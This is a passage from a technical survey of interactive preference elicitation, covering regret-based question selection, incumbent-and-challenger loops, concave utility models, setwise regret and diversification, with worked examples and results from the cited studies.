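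In simulations, the two phases together needed fewer questions than either did alone, and about as many as a 2024 algorithm by Ge and colleagues, whose bound of d log(d/ε) is close to the theoretical minimum. In the study with people, the researchers also collected written explanations of the answers and gave these to large language models. None of the models predicted choices better than the weighted sum did, which is some evidence that the weighted sum adequately described the participants' preferences.

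The researchers then combined the participants' utility functions and searched for an allocation policy that scored well. The policy they found achieved 95% of the utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both figures are measured by the learned utility function, so they show that the optimisation worked and that the current policy serves other priorities, but not whether about 40 questions per person captured what the participants value.

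### Questions for choosing and questions for ranking

When the alternatives are on a fixed list, the analyst can score questions by the number of candidates or by entropy. Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems*, compared rules of both kinds under various assumptions about how likely each answer is. They modelled utility as a sum of piecewise linear functions, and ran each rule on artificial and real problems until one alternative was certain to be the person's favourite. For simpler problems, they worked out the whole tree of questions and answers, which gave the exact average and maximum interview lengths. For harder ones, they simulated many people and followed each one's answers through the tree.

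Choosing questions carefully helped most when there were many alternatives, few attributes and few pieces in each curve. In *Nowe metody dezagregacji preferencji i analizy post factum z wykorzystaniem modelu wiedzy*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Ciomek (2019) reports that one of the rules that did well was to minimise the expected number of potentially optimal alternatives after the next answer. He suggests considering the worst case when interviewing one person and the average when interviewing many. This seems sensible, since with only one person there are no shorter interviews to offset a long one.

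Ranking all the alternatives requires different questions. Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models*, studied rules based on four kinds of information:

- which pairs are already settled under every utility function
- the best and worst rank that each alternative can have
- the share of utility functions that favour one alternative of a pair over the other
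- the share that give an alternative a particular rank.

According to Ciomek's thesis, one of the most effective rules was to ask the question that minimises the expected number of pairs left unsettled. In the five-alternative example, nine of the ten pairs are unsettled at the start. The answer to "A or C?" settles all six pairs that don't include B, and leaves 1.5 pairs unsettled on average. "A or B?" leaves five on average, because the answer "B" settles little about the order of the other alternatives. "A or C?" is therefore the better question for an analyst who needs a ranking, but not for one who needs only a choice.

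Ciomek and colleagues also tested their rules for ranking in an experiment in which 101 people answered questions about ten mobile phone packages with four attributes. The results confirmed the simulations' findings about which rules were best.

### The ceiling on what a good question can save

Choosing questions cleverly can't save many questions on a short list, because n − 1 correct answers are always enough for n alternatives, or k − 1 if only k of them are potentially optimal. The analyst can stay within this limit by comparing only alternatives that are still strictly potentially optimal, because each answer then eliminates the loser. The program that halves the interval isn't guaranteed to stay within the limit, which is why it sometimes needed a third question.

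*Testing the efficiency of two pairwise comparison methods in discrete multiple criteria* (2003) measured how far two older methods stayed below this ceiling. One assumed that utility has a particular curved shape (quasi-concave), and the other modelled preferences through differences between alternatives. The tests used random lists of 50 to 200 alternatives with two to six attributes, and simulated people with several kinds of utility function. Both methods saved fewer comparisons than earlier publications reported, and the savings shrank very rapidly as attributes were added.

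Ciomek and colleagues found the same pattern with newer rules, so the cause is probably not a defect of the older methods. An analyst can infer a lot about all the other flats from one answer about two of them when there are few attributes. With many, each flat can be the favourite for a different reason, like the eight flats that each excelled on a different attribute. An analyst with a long list of flats and many attributes may save more of the person's time by agreeing on a tolerable loss than by improving how questions are scored.

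### Sharpening the comparison that matters

In the method of Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, each answer is a ratio that may be somewhat wrong, so the program weighs the answers instead of cutting a polyhedron. Comparing every pair of 15 alternatives would take 105 questions, but if the person only wants the best one, comparing two clearly inferior alternatives wastes effort.

Suppose she has compared a with b and b with c. The analyst can multiply the two ratios to estimate how a compares with c, but this estimate contains the errors of both answers, so on a logarithmic scale its variance is twice that of a single answer. If he now asks about a and c directly and combines all three answers, the variance falls to two thirds of that of a single answer. In general, if the variance of the estimate is R times that of a single answer, a direct question reduces it to R/(1 + R) times. The same formulas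 give the electrical resistance between two points in a network where each comparison is a resistor. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek proved that no other single question reduces the variance as much.

This theorem shows how to sharpen a given comparison but not which comparison to sharpen. To choose one, their program uses a simple rule of thumb. It ranks the alternatives by the answers so far and asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked alternative she hasn't yet compared with it. It ranks them again after each answer, so the leader can change. In simulations, this re-ranking worked better than a simpler, fixed order of questions, most of all in large problems with few questions allowed. The program was also significantly more accurate than an older adaptive rule by Patrick Harker in most tests with more than 11 alternatives. Neither the program nor a stronger version of Harker's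 rule was clearly better, because one was more accurate and the other needed fewer questions.

### Looking more than one question ahead

The question with the best one-step score is not always the best one to ask first. Suppose there are five flats, and each is best in turn as w rises from 0 to 1, the first up to w = 0.4 and each of the others over an interval of length 0.15. Comparing the second flat with the third splits the range of w at 0.55. This gains 0.99 bits, more than any other question, and also leaves the fewest candidates on average. Comparing the first with the second splits the range at 0.4 and gains 0.97 bits.

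Yet the analyst needs fewer questions on average if he starts with the cut at 0.4. He has a 40% chance of finishing after one answer. Otherwise four equal intervals remain, and he needs two more questions to identify the right one, so his average is 2.2 questions. If he starts at 0.55, he always needs at least two questions, and he may be left with three equal intervals after the first, which he can't divide evenly. His average is then 2.3.

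Looking two questions ahead would not correct this. After two questions, the plan that starts at 0.55 has an expected remaining entropy of 0.3 bits, and the plan that starts at 0.4 has 0.6. The cut at 0.4 is better only if the analyst follows both plans to the end. If the person will answer only two questions, the cut at 0.55 is the right start, because it has a 70% chance of settling the choice, compared with 40% for the cut at 0.4. The best first question therefore depends on how many more can be asked.

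Following every plan to the end is seldom possible. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, which give 90 combinations of a question and an answer. If no pair is repeated, there are about 680,000 possible sequences of three questions with their answers, and 4.7 billion of five. Ciomek and colleagues used rules of thumb instead because the number of possibilities grows factorially in the worst case.

*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the promising parts of this tree by using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from board-game programs. Before each real question, the program simulates many interviews. It starts more of them with questions that have worked well in earlier simulations, but still tries some of the others. It then asks the question that it estimates will give the largest total reduction in uncertainty over the rest of the interview,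 whose length is fixed in advance.

The program has to re-estimate the person's preferences for each imaginary answer, so it must calculate quickly. Wang and colleagues represent what is known about the preferences as a probability distribution over utility functions, and approximate the new distribution in less than a second. An answer makes some functions less likely but doesn't exclude any, so one mistaken answer can't remove the right function. In tests on real and artificial data, their program reduced uncertainty more than rules based only on the next answer, and estimated the simulated preferences more accurately within a limited number of questions.

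These results come from work that aimed to learn the whole utility function, so they don't show how much a deeper search would help someone who only has to choose. The gain may be small on a short list. For the five flats, even a perfect search would save only one question per ten interviews.

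## Intensification: testing the current best against a challenger

An analyst who only has to find the best alternative doesn't need to score every possible question. He can keep one alternative as the incumbent, the best candidate so far, and ask only about rivals that might beat it. This way of asking is intensification, and it works as a loop:

1. For each rival b of the incumbent a, compute R(a, b), the most that the person could gain under any function in U by switching from a to b.
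2. If no R(a, b) is positive, stop and recommend a.
3. Otherwise, make the rival with the largest R(a, b) the challenger, and ask the person which of the two she prefers.
4. Remove from U every function that contradicts her answer, keep the winner as the incumbent, and go back to step 1.

The loop stops exactly when the incumbent is necessarily optimal, because that is when its maximum regret is zero.

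Suppose the analyst starts the five-alternative example with A as the incumbent, and the person prefers C to A and then B to C.

| Incumbent | Remaining values of w | Possible gain from switching | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | B 5, C 8, D 6, E 4 | C |
| C | 0 to 1/2 | A 0, B 1, D 0, E 0 | B |
| B | 3/8 to 1/2 | A −1, C 0, D −1/2, E −1 | none |

B is necessarily optimal after two answers, although the person has never compared it with A, D or E.

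With n alternatives, the loop takes at most n − 1 questions. After each answer, the winner is at least as good as the loser under every remaining function, and so is any later incumbent that beats the winner. An alternative that has lost can therefore never return as a challenger. For the same reason, the largest possible gain never rises. Here it falls from 8 to 1 to 0. After each answer, the analyst can tell the person this figure, which is the most she could lose by stopping.

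### Choosing the incumbent

Starting from A, the analyst needs two questions whatever the person prefers. If he starts from B, A and C could each beat B by 3 points, so he first asks "A or B?" or "B or C?". These are also the best first questions by entropy, and with either one he needs only 1.63 questions in total on average.

B is a good first incumbent because it has the smallest maximum regret. The current-solution strategy of Boutilier and colleagues chooses the incumbent this way after each answer, then asks for a comparison with the rival that causes its maximum regret. The new incumbent may not be the winner of the last comparison. After the answer "B over A", B has a maximum regret of 3, while C and D each have 2, so the program drops B even though it just won.

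If the program picks C, a comparison with B settles the choice. If it picks D, the challenger is C, and the person has to think about an alternative that can't be best for her. Should she prefer C, the analyst still has to ask about B and C. He can avoid the detour by allowing only potentially optimal alternatives as incumbents, or by averaging over the possible weights. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) takes the second route. It replaces R(a, b) with an expected regret, the average over U of

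max{0, u(b) − u(a)}.

If all values of w up to 5/8 are equally likely, the largest expected regret is 0.4 for C and 0.8 for D. The program then picks C and compares it with B.

Boutilier and colleagues overlook some ties when they argue that the person can always answer a current-solution question either way without contradicting herself. Suppose the alternatives have scores (5, 5), (10, 5) and (0, 10), and the person has said nothing yet. The first two both have a maximum regret of 5, so the program may take the first as the current best and the second as its challenger. But the second dominates the first, so the person doesn't need to compare them. The analyst can prevent such questions by deleting dominated alternatives after every answer.

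A question that leaves out the incumbent may also reduce regret fastest. At the start of the example, the incumbent is B, which has the smallest maximum regret, 3. Asking "A or B?" reduces minimax regret to 0 if the person prefers A but only to 2 if she prefers B, whereas asking "A or C?" reduces it to 1 either way. An analyst who tolerates a regret of 1 should therefore ask about A and C.

In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier score questions directly by how much they reduce minimax regret. They found that a program considering only the worse answer can stall, because sometimes every question has an answer that brings no improvement. Weighting the two answers by their probabilities avoids this, and it worked considerably better than the other scores they tested.

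### Tests with simulated people

Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategy on simulated people by asking whether a single number in the utility function, such as the value of a particular feature of a car, lies above the middle of its possible range. The program considers only numbers that affect the incumbent or the challenger, and asks about the one with the widest range. The researchers also described a version that asks people to compare the incumbent with the challenger, and expected it to do well, but did not test it in these experiments.

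For rental cars, with 150 unknown numbers, 80 questions reduced minimax regret from 18% of the best car's utility to under 2%, and 160 reduced it almost to zero. For houses, about 120 questions reduced it from 40% to under 5%. These figures are averages over 45 simulated people who never made a mistake in their answers. On problems small enough for the comparison, the strategy reduced regret almost as fast as a program that calculated the average effect of every available question.

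A simpler strategy halves the widest range in the whole utility function, whether or not that range affects the leading candidates. Unlike the current-solution strategy, it guarantees that with n unknown numbers, the widest range is at most half as wide after n questions. But it reduced regret much more slowly, because it asked about combinations of features that no available car or house had.

Before every question, the current-solution strategy needs a minimax calculation, which took 83 seconds on average for the cars. When the researchers cut the calculation off after five seconds, the questions were about as good. An approximate incumbent and challenger seem to be enough for choosing questions, provided the analyst does an exact calculation before ending the questioning.

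Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, added comparisons of only a few attributes at a time, with the related attributes fixed at reference levels. They tested several mixtures of questions on rental cars and on a database of 186 flats. These small comparisons were very effective for the first ten or so questions, but then became less effective than questions about numerical bounds. Only the strategies that also asked about complete alternatives reduced regret to zero. This makes sense, since someone can compare kitchens with kitchens and views with views without revealing how good a view would make up for a bad kitchen.

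The loop also works when the person uses a term that the program has no definition for. *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, by Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, describes a customer who wants a safe car but has her own definition of safety. The program searches for the combination of rival, weights and definition under which the incumbent falls furthest short of the rival. If her definition turns out to require side airbags and no car in her price range has them, the program doesn't need the rest of the definition.

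### Concave utilities

A weighted sum can't represent someone who values extra space more in a central flat, perhaps because she would have more guests there. Argyris, Morton and Figueira (2014), in *CUT*, replace it with the weaker assumption that utility is concave and never falls when a score rises. Concavity means that the utility of a mixture of two alternatives is at least the weighted average of their utilities, using the mixture's weights. Roughly, each further step in the same direction adds no more utility than the one before.

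Such a function has no short list of weights that could serve as unknowns. The program works instead with the alternatives that the person has already compared, together with two artificial ones whose utilities fix the scale. For each of these alternatives k, with scores z_k, the unknowns are a utility v_k, a constant β_k and a slope for each attribute, which must be zero or positive. If w_k · z stands for the sum of the slopes multiplied by the scores z, the conditions are

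v_k = w_k · z_k + β_k for every k

v_j ≤ w_k · z_j + β_k for every j and k.

If a concave function gives the alternatives their utilities, then each alternative has a flat surface that passes through its own utility and lies on or above the utilities of all the others. With one attribute, the surface is a line. Suppose flats of 20, 40 and 60 square metres have utilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. A line that passes through 0.3 at 40 square metres and is at least 0.2 at 20 is at most 0.4 at 60, which is below 0.7, so no concave function gives these utilities.

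Argyris and colleagues proved that a list of utilities satisfies the conditions exactly when some nondecreasing concave function produces it. The conditions are linear in the unknowns, so the utility set is again a polyhedron. An answer that a is preferred to b adds the constraint v_a ≥ v_b.

This polyhedron allows many more preferences than the one for weighted sums. D (4, 8) is never best under a weighted sum, but it is the best of the five alternatives for someone whose utility is the smaller of the first score and half the second. That function is concave and gives D 4 points, B 3.5, E 3, C 2 and A 1. The analyst can still use answers about some alternatives to learn about others. If the person prefers both A (10, 2) and C (2, 10) to D, then E (6, 6), an equal mixture of A and C, must be at least as good for her as D.

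To test the incumbent against an alternative o that the person hasn't seen, the program solves

maximise v_o − v_incumbent

subject to v_o ≤ w_k · z_o + β_k for every k, and the conditions above.

It solves one such linear program for each alternative on the list and chooses the one with the largest possible gain as the challenger. It drops alternatives that can't gain anything. When the alternatives are too numerous to list, as with combinations of projects, a single larger program searches all of them at once. Some of its unknowns can only be 0 or 1, which makes it harder to solve.

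### Why the loop converges

With a finite list, the loop runs out of challengers. Argyris and colleagues proved that even with infinitely many alternatives, the incumbent's utility converges to the highest utility available. Their theorem assumes that the person has a concave utility function and that all her answers agree with it. It also assumes that the set of available scores is closed and bounded, and that every score is above some positive minimum.

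The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the possible gain never falls below some positive amount Δ. If a challenger had almost the same scores as an earlier alternative, a tiny improvement in scores would have raised utility by at least Δ. Because utility is concave, each repeated subtraction of that improvement would then lower utility by at least Δ. Before any score reached zero, utility would have fallen below that of an alternative with zeros on every attribute, which is impossible. Each challenger must therefore lie at least a fixed distance from all earlier ones. Only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded set, so the challengers can't go on for ever.

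The theorem doesn't give a useful limit on the number of questions, because the number of points that fit into the set grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The person would lose patience long before reaching the limit.

### Seven analysts and a hundred flats

Argyris and colleagues tested the method on seven professional analysts, who imagined moving to Paris for six months and had to choose one of 100 flats from a rental website. The flats differed in number of bedrooms, average bedroom size, leisure time left after work and commuting, and monthly income left after costs. In each round, the analysts compared a challenger with the incumbent and said whether their preference was weak, moderate or strong. They could also rank the challenger among the flats they had already seen. The program then showed them how much they might still gain, and they decided whether to continue.

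All seven continued until the possible gain was zero. They reached their favourite flat after 10 rounds on average and needed 21 rounds to prove that it was the best. This took between 25 minutes and an hour, and 43 minutes on average. Of the 100 flats, 33 were no better than some other flat on any attribute. Going through the remaining 67 one by one would have taken 66 comparisons, but would not have required the additional judgements about strength and rank.

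In one analyst's full record, the early challengers included a flat with five bedrooms of 5 square metres each and another with four bedrooms of 7 square metres each. He strongly preferred the incumbent to both. These flats would suit someone who cared about little except the number of bedrooms, and he had not yet said anything to rule out such preferences.

His favourite was the last flat he saw, in round 16, so the proof required no further questions. But it was hardly different from his incumbent after round 9. Both flats had two bedrooms and left him six hours of leisure. All he gained from the last seven rounds was 56 pounds more a month, with 1 square metre less per bedroom.

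### Asking how strong a preference is

Argyris and colleagues also simulated managers deciding which of 21 research projects a technology company should fund. The projects can be combined into about two million portfolios, some of which exceed the budget. Each portfolio had three total scores, one each for revenue, innovativeness and strategic fit. One simulated manager judged a portfolio by the lowest of its three scores. The table gives the results for this manager when the budget was half the total cost of the projects.

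| What the manager reports | Rounds until the best portfolio is found | Rounds until it is proved best | Comparisons until it is proved best | Computing time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which portfolio is better | 9 | 42 | 41 | 2,814 |
| Also how strong the preference is | 9 | 24 | 23 | 423 |
| Also a ranking of the top five | 9 | 23 | 57 | 218 |
| Both strength and ranking | 8 | 16 | 36 | 75 |

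Asking whether each preference is weak, moderate or strong reduced the number of rounds from 42 to 24 and the computing time more than sixfold. If the manager has a strong preference for a over b and a weak one for c over d, the program can add

v_a − v_b ≥ v_c − v_d,

which it couldn't infer from the two preferences alone. The ranking saved about as many rounds, but the manager had to make more comparisons, since placing a new portfolio among the top five can take several. The benefits were smaller when the problem was easier. With a budget of a quarter of the total cost, reporting strength reduced the number of rounds from 15 to 10, and with three quarters from 16 to 13.

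People will probably gain less than the simulated managers did, because the managers judged the strength of their preferences without error. Four of the seven analysts who chose flats found the strength question harder than ranking. Most of the contradictions in their answers were between a ranking and a judgement of strength, and in those cases they always changed the judgement of strength.

### Finding the best alternative and proving it

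The simulated manager had the best portfolio after 9 rounds, but without information about strength or rank it took 33 more rounds to prove that no other portfolio was better. The gap was even larger for a second manager, who judged portfolios by the product of the three scores. With the smallest budget, the first portfolio the program proposed was the best, but proving this took until round 25.

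Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar pattern when a program had to plan a series of actions. The 50 unknowns were how much the person valued each action in each situation. The current-solution strategy found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, but needed almost 100 to reduce minimax regret to zero.

After the best alternative has come up, proving that it is best can take as many comparisons again, because every remaining rival has to be ruled out. With the eight flats that each score 1 on a different attribute, finding the best flat takes 3.5 comparisons on average if they come up in random order, but the proof always takes all seven. The possible gain stays at 1 until the last answer, because the person might still care only about the attribute of a flat she hasn't seen, so it doesn't help in deciding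 when to stop.

If each of the 21 flats an analyst saw had been equally likely to be his favourite, the favourite would have come eleventh on average. The actual average was 10, which is little evidence that the program showed good flats early. In the simulations with portfolios, the best portfolio usually came up much earlier than it would have by chance.

Whether it is worth continuing until the incumbent is proven best depends on how quickly the possible gain falls. Argyris and colleagues also recorded when it dropped below 10 units, which was always less than 5% of the best portfolio's value. For the manager in the table, this happened after 10 of the 42 rounds in the basic version. In every simulation, the incumbent was already the best portfolio when the possible gain fell below 10 units, so stopping then would have led to the same choice.

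The manager wouldn't have known this at the time, but would have known that the possible loss was small. The analysts wanted the proof anyway, but they had set aside an hour and a half to try out a new method. Someone looking for a flat after work may not be as patient.

### What the incumbent's rivals leave untested

A program that asks only about the incumbent and its challengers may learn very little about the rest of U. Regan and Boutilier added up the ranges of all the unknown numbers before and after the questions. The total fell to 67.8% of its original value with the current-solution strategy, and to 15.6% with a strategy that always halved the widest range. The current-solution strategy asked no questions about most of the numbers and up to eight about a few of them.

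If the incumbent is necessarily optimal, this avoids unnecessary questions, because nothing the person could say about the other numbers would change her choice. It is a disadvantage if the list of alternatives changes. As Zilberstein and colleagues point out, a small regret for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another, while a good estimate of the weights does. They also object that regret-based methods limit the loss only after the fact, and that the number of questions they will need can't be known in advance. That is less of a problem for a short, fixed list, since n − 1 comparisons are always enough.

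Leaving parts of U untested is riskier when the analyst stops before he has a proof, especially if he chose challengers because they were close to the incumbent. Suppose he guesses that w is about 0.45. B then has the highest utility, 7, and C is second with 6.4, so he asks the person to compare them. She prefers B, and he recommends it because it has beaten the runner-up. But her answer implies only that w is at least 3/8. If w is above 5/8, A is better for her than B, by up to 3 points.

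CUT deals with this problem by considering every utility function in U when it chooses the challenger. After B has beaten C, the largest possible gain is 3 points, from A at w = 1, so A is the next challenger even if the analyst thinks such weights unlikely. The program can't stop while any function in U makes another alternative better than the incumbent. If the person's answers are right and her utility is concave, this protects her from a bad guess by the analyst.

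A drawback is that many early challengers are extreme. The largest gain usually occurs at a corner of the polyhedron, where the person cares about very few things, which is why a flat with five tiny bedrooms came up in the third round. The order of the challengers also depends only on how much they might gain over the incumbent. Someone still finding out what she wants may learn more from a varied selection of good flats than from a series of extremes. Argyris and colleagues acknowledge that people might benefit more from a systematic way of exploring the alternatives, and leave open whether a program could offer this and still be sure to converge.

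## Diversification: bringing in alternatives from untested parts of the utility set

Suppose the incumbent and its closest rivals are flats in the same building, which differ in rent and size but not in distance from the city centre. However many of these flats the person compares, her answers restrict only the ratio between the weights on rent and size. The weight on distance could still be anything from 0 to 1. If it is high, she would be better off with a flat closer to the centre, which she has not been shown.

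The incumbent-and-challenger loop would find that flat, because it looks for the largest possible gain over all of U. But the analyst may be unable to search all the alternatives before every question, and the loop includes the incumbent in every comparison even when another pair would be more informative. Diversification means asking about alternatives that rank highly under utility functions in parts of U that earlier questions haven't tested, whether or not the comparison includes the incumbent.

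The terms intensification and diversification come from search heuristics, particularly tabu search, which Fred Glover developed in the 1980s for problems with too many solutions to check one by one. A program intensifies when it looks for improvements close to the best solutions it has found, and diversifies when it moves to regions it has rarely visited. In preference elicitation, the terms describe two purposes of questions rather than phases of a standard algorithm. A single question can serve both purposes. If B is the incumbent in the five-alternative example, asking "A or B?" tests B and also brings in an alternative from the far end of the range of weights.

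### Questions from the corners

A simple way to find varied alternatives is to ask what would be best at the extremes of U. Benabbou and Lust (2019), in *An Interactive Polyhedral Approach for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Incomplete Preference Information*, do this in four steps:

1. Find all the corners of the feasible polyhedron.
2. For each corner, find the alternative that would be best if the person had exactly those weights, and put it on a short list.
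3. Compute the minimax regret within the short list. If it is no higher than the tolerated level, stop and recommend the alternative that achieves it.
4. Otherwise, ask the person to compare two alternatives on the short list, cut the polyhedron and go back to step 1.

In the example, C is best at the corner w = 0 and A is best at the corner w = 1. If the person prefers C, the corners move to 0 and 1/2, where C and B are best. If she then prefers B, the corners move to 3/8 and 1/2, and B is best at both, so the program stops. The program always needs two questions, while an analyst who starts with B as the incumbent needs 1.63 on average.

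The short list omits most alternatives, but it includes the best one at each corner. The recommended alternative therefore falls short of the best by no more than the tolerated level at every corner and, by the corner test, everywhere in the polyhedron.

An alternative that is best only in the middle of U appears once the answers have moved the corners. Benabbou and Lust illustrate this with spanning trees, which are networks that connect a set of points without forming loops. Each link has three kinds of cost. The first short list contained trees with total costs of (15, 17, 14), (23, 8, 16) and (17, 16, 11). The best tree for the person in the example had costs of (19, 9, 14), none of which was the lowest of its kind. It appeared after the first answer, and two more answers proved it was the best.

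Benabbou and Lust also compared three ways of picking the pair in step 4: the two alternatives whose scores were furthest apart, two at random, or the incumbent and its challenger. The table gives each method's averages over 30 runs for trees with 100 points and for round trips through 100 cities, both with six criteria. The simulated people made no mistakes.

| Pair | Questions until best tree found | Questions until proved | Questions until best route found | Questions until proved | Seconds (routes) |
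|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest apart | 38.7 | 49.1 | 30.2 | 41.7 | 586 |
| Random | 40.0 | 51.5 | 32.8 | 45.0 | 981 |
| Incumbent and challenger | 62.1 | 75.7 | 39.2 | 68.8 | 1,618 |

Surprisingly, random pairs did much better than the incumbent and its challenger. Benabbou and Lust attribute this to the incumbent often surviving a question and appearing again in the next one. Comparing two alternatives about which the program has no information can provide more information. Random pairs did almost as well as the most distant ones, so varying the questions seems to matter more than choosing alternatives that are far apart.

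For the largest trees, minimax regret fell equally fast with all three methods during the first 20 questions, and by then it was close to zero. After about 30 questions, it fell more slowly when the program kept using the incumbent. The varied questions therefore mainly helped to prove which tree was best, and someone who accepts a small possible loss would have stopped before the methods diverged. When the tolerated regret was 10% of the largest possible error, the program that used the most distant pairs never needed more than 20 questions.

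The main weakness of the corner method is the large number of corners. For the largest trees, the program solved about 1,260 problems with known weights in each interview. This is quick for trees, but finding the shortest route through 100 cities is much harder, so even the best version took almost ten minutes.

### Showing the person a sample

Varied alternatives can also help the person form her preferences. *The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation* (2006) notes that psychological studies have found that people construct their preferences as they learn about the available products. Someone who has seen only flats in one building may not know how much she would enjoy living near the centre.

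Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Using a Set of Additive Value Functions*, built a procedure around this kind of learning. The person first sees a representative sample of the alternatives. If she likes one enough, she takes it. Otherwise she compares some of them, and the program works out which preferences now hold necessarily, and which possibly, among all the alternatives. She uses these results to choose the next sample. She can also take back an answer or return to an earlier round.

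Their example has 20 alternatives with scores on five attributes. An imaginary person sees six of them, likes none, and makes three comparisons, one at a time. After the second comparison, 11 of the 20 alternatives remain, meaning that no other alternative is necessarily preferred to them. After the third, fewer remain, and she is satisfied with two of them, numbers 14 and 17, which were not among the six she first saw.

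Her second comparison shows how answers about a sample can help rank alternatives outside it. She prefers number 4 to number 5, which differ only on the second and third attributes. So for her, an increase from 164.375 to 181.75 on the second attribute is worth more than one from 16.5 to 54 on the third. Number 17 and number 9 also differ only on these two attributes. Number 17's advantage on the second (181.75 against 147) is larger than number 4's was over number 5, and its disadvantage on the third (16.5 against 41.5) is smaller. She must therefore prefer number 17 to number 9, although she has seen neither.

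This example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it, because the person and her answers are invented. Figueira and colleagues keep the same six alternatives in the sample throughout, and they don't say how to choose a representative sample. Their procedure stops when the person is satisfied, though she might still like another alternative better.

### Setwise regret

One way to choose a sample is to make sure that everybody whose utility function is in U would find something good in it. Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson (2021), in *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation*, measure this by the setwise regret of a set S of alternatives:

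the largest value, over all u in U, of (the highest u(a) in 𝒜 − the highest u(b) in S).

This is the most the person could lose by having to choose from S instead of from 𝒜, if she picks her favourite in S. If S contains a single alternative, its setwise regret is the ordinary maximum regret. The table gives the setwise regret of every pair in the example before any questions.

| Pair | Setwise regret |
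|---|---|
| A and C | 1 |
| A and D | 2 |
| A and B, B and C, B and D, or B and E | 3 |
| A and E, C and E, or D and E | 4 |
| C and D | 6 |

A and C are the best pair to show, although each has a maximum regret of 8 by itself, because one of them is always within a point of the best alternative. B and E have the smallest maximum regrets, 3 and 4, but showing E with B is useless because B dominates E. The individually best alternatives can therefore be a poor selection.

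Setwise regret also differs from ordinary variety, because two flats may look very different and still suit the same kind of person. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, object to recommender systems that measure diversity by product attributes without considering what users might want. In their view, a good set contains a highly preferred option for each of many plausible utility functions.

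Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the best set of a given size to recommend is also a best question of that size to ask. They judge a question by the minimax regret that would remain after the least helpful answer.

Suppose a set has a setwise regret of *r* and the person picks alternative *a* from it. Then *a* is the best member of the set under every utility function that remains in *U*, so the analyst can recommend *a* with a maximum regret of at most *r*. A set that is good to recommend is therefore at least as good when used as a question.

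Suppose the least helpful answer to a question would leave a minimax regret of r. We can form a new set by replacing each alternative in the question with the one the analyst would recommend if the person picked it. Whichever function in U is right, the person would pick some alternative in the original question, and its replacement is within r of the best. The new set therefore has a setwise regret of at most r, so no question can guarantee a minimax regret lower than the setwise regret of the best set.

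For example, the question "D or E?" splits the range of w at 1/2. The analyst would recommend C after the answer "D" and A after the answer "E", each with a maximum regret of 1. Replacing D with C and E with A gives the best pair to show. Both questions provide the same information, but if the person has to leave after answering, she is better off having seen A and C.

The replacement step can also improve a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) proved in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that if a program starts with the incumbent and its challenger and repeats this step until nothing changes, the final question is at least as good as the original. In the example, the incumbent is B and the challenger could be A. The question "A or B?" may leave a regret of 2. The replacement step keeps A and replaces B with either C or D, which tie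 at a regret of 2. If the program picks D, the next round replaces it with C. The final question is "A or C?", which leaves a regret of 1.

Repeated replacement can get stuck at a set that isn't the best, but it is fast. Viappiani and Boutilier give computing times for a version of the method that uses probabilities over U and measures sets and questions by expected utility. With 506 products, finding the best question directly took two weeks, finding the best set took two days, and repeated replacement took 0.05 seconds. In most of their simulations, which had hundreds of options, the best product appeared after a few questions.

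They conclude that there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, so a program doesn't need separate phases for learning and recommending, and the person can stop whenever she sees something she likes. But their theorem covers only the next question, and over a whole interview there is still a trade-off between making a good recommendation now and keeping the interview short. In the example, "A or C?" is the best next question, but an analyst who wants to be certain of the best alternative needs fewer questions on average if he starts with "A or B?".

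Finding the best set exactly is slow because there are so many sets. 200 flats give 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million sets of three. Toffano and colleagues reduce the work by testing many sets at once at a few chosen weights. Suppose the best pair found so far is A and C, with a setwise regret of 1. A better pair would need, at every weight, a member less than one point from the best alternative. Only C qualifies at w = 0, only B at w = 1/2, and only A at w = 1, so no pair can be better. When several alternatives qualify at each weight, a logic solver checks whether any set of the required size includes at least one of them for every chosen weight.

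Showing A, B and C together reduces setwise regret to zero. The three flats form the smallest equivalent subset, a concept Toffano and Wilson studied, and asking the person which of them she likes best would settle the choice at once. With 20 strictly potentially optimal flats, she would have to look at all 20 to get the same guarantee, so an analyst will usually show a few and accept some regret.

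### When nobody can list the alternatives

A delivery company's manager can't compare every route through 50 cities. Large portfolios of projects are also too numerous to compare one by one, as are policies, which specify what to do in every situation that might arise. For many such problems, a program can find the best alternative quickly once the weights are given, and the difficulty is finding out which weights to use.

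One solution is to ask questions while the program builds an alternative. To build a minimum spanning tree, a standard method starts at one point and repeatedly adds the best link to a new point. If the weights are unknown, the program may be unable to determine which link is best, so it asks the person to compare two. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) takes a similar approach to policies. The program works backwards from the last decisions to the first, asking about the person's utilities until it can guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

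Such questions can be wasteful, because a choice between two links may hardly affect the final tree. For trees with 100 points and six criteria, Benabbou and Lust found that this method needed 94 questions even with its best way of choosing them, compared with 49 for the corner method. However, this method had smaller errors when very few questions were allowed. It also assumes that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If someone judges a route mainly by its worst criterion, a good first half doesn't imply a good route.

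Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, instead ask only about complete alternatives. RIGA is a genetic algorithm, a type of program that breeds new candidates by combining and randomly changing old ones. Most such programs breed solutions, such as routes, but RIGA breeds weights:

1. It finds the best alternative at each corner of the polyhedron and puts it into a pool, together with the weights of that corner.
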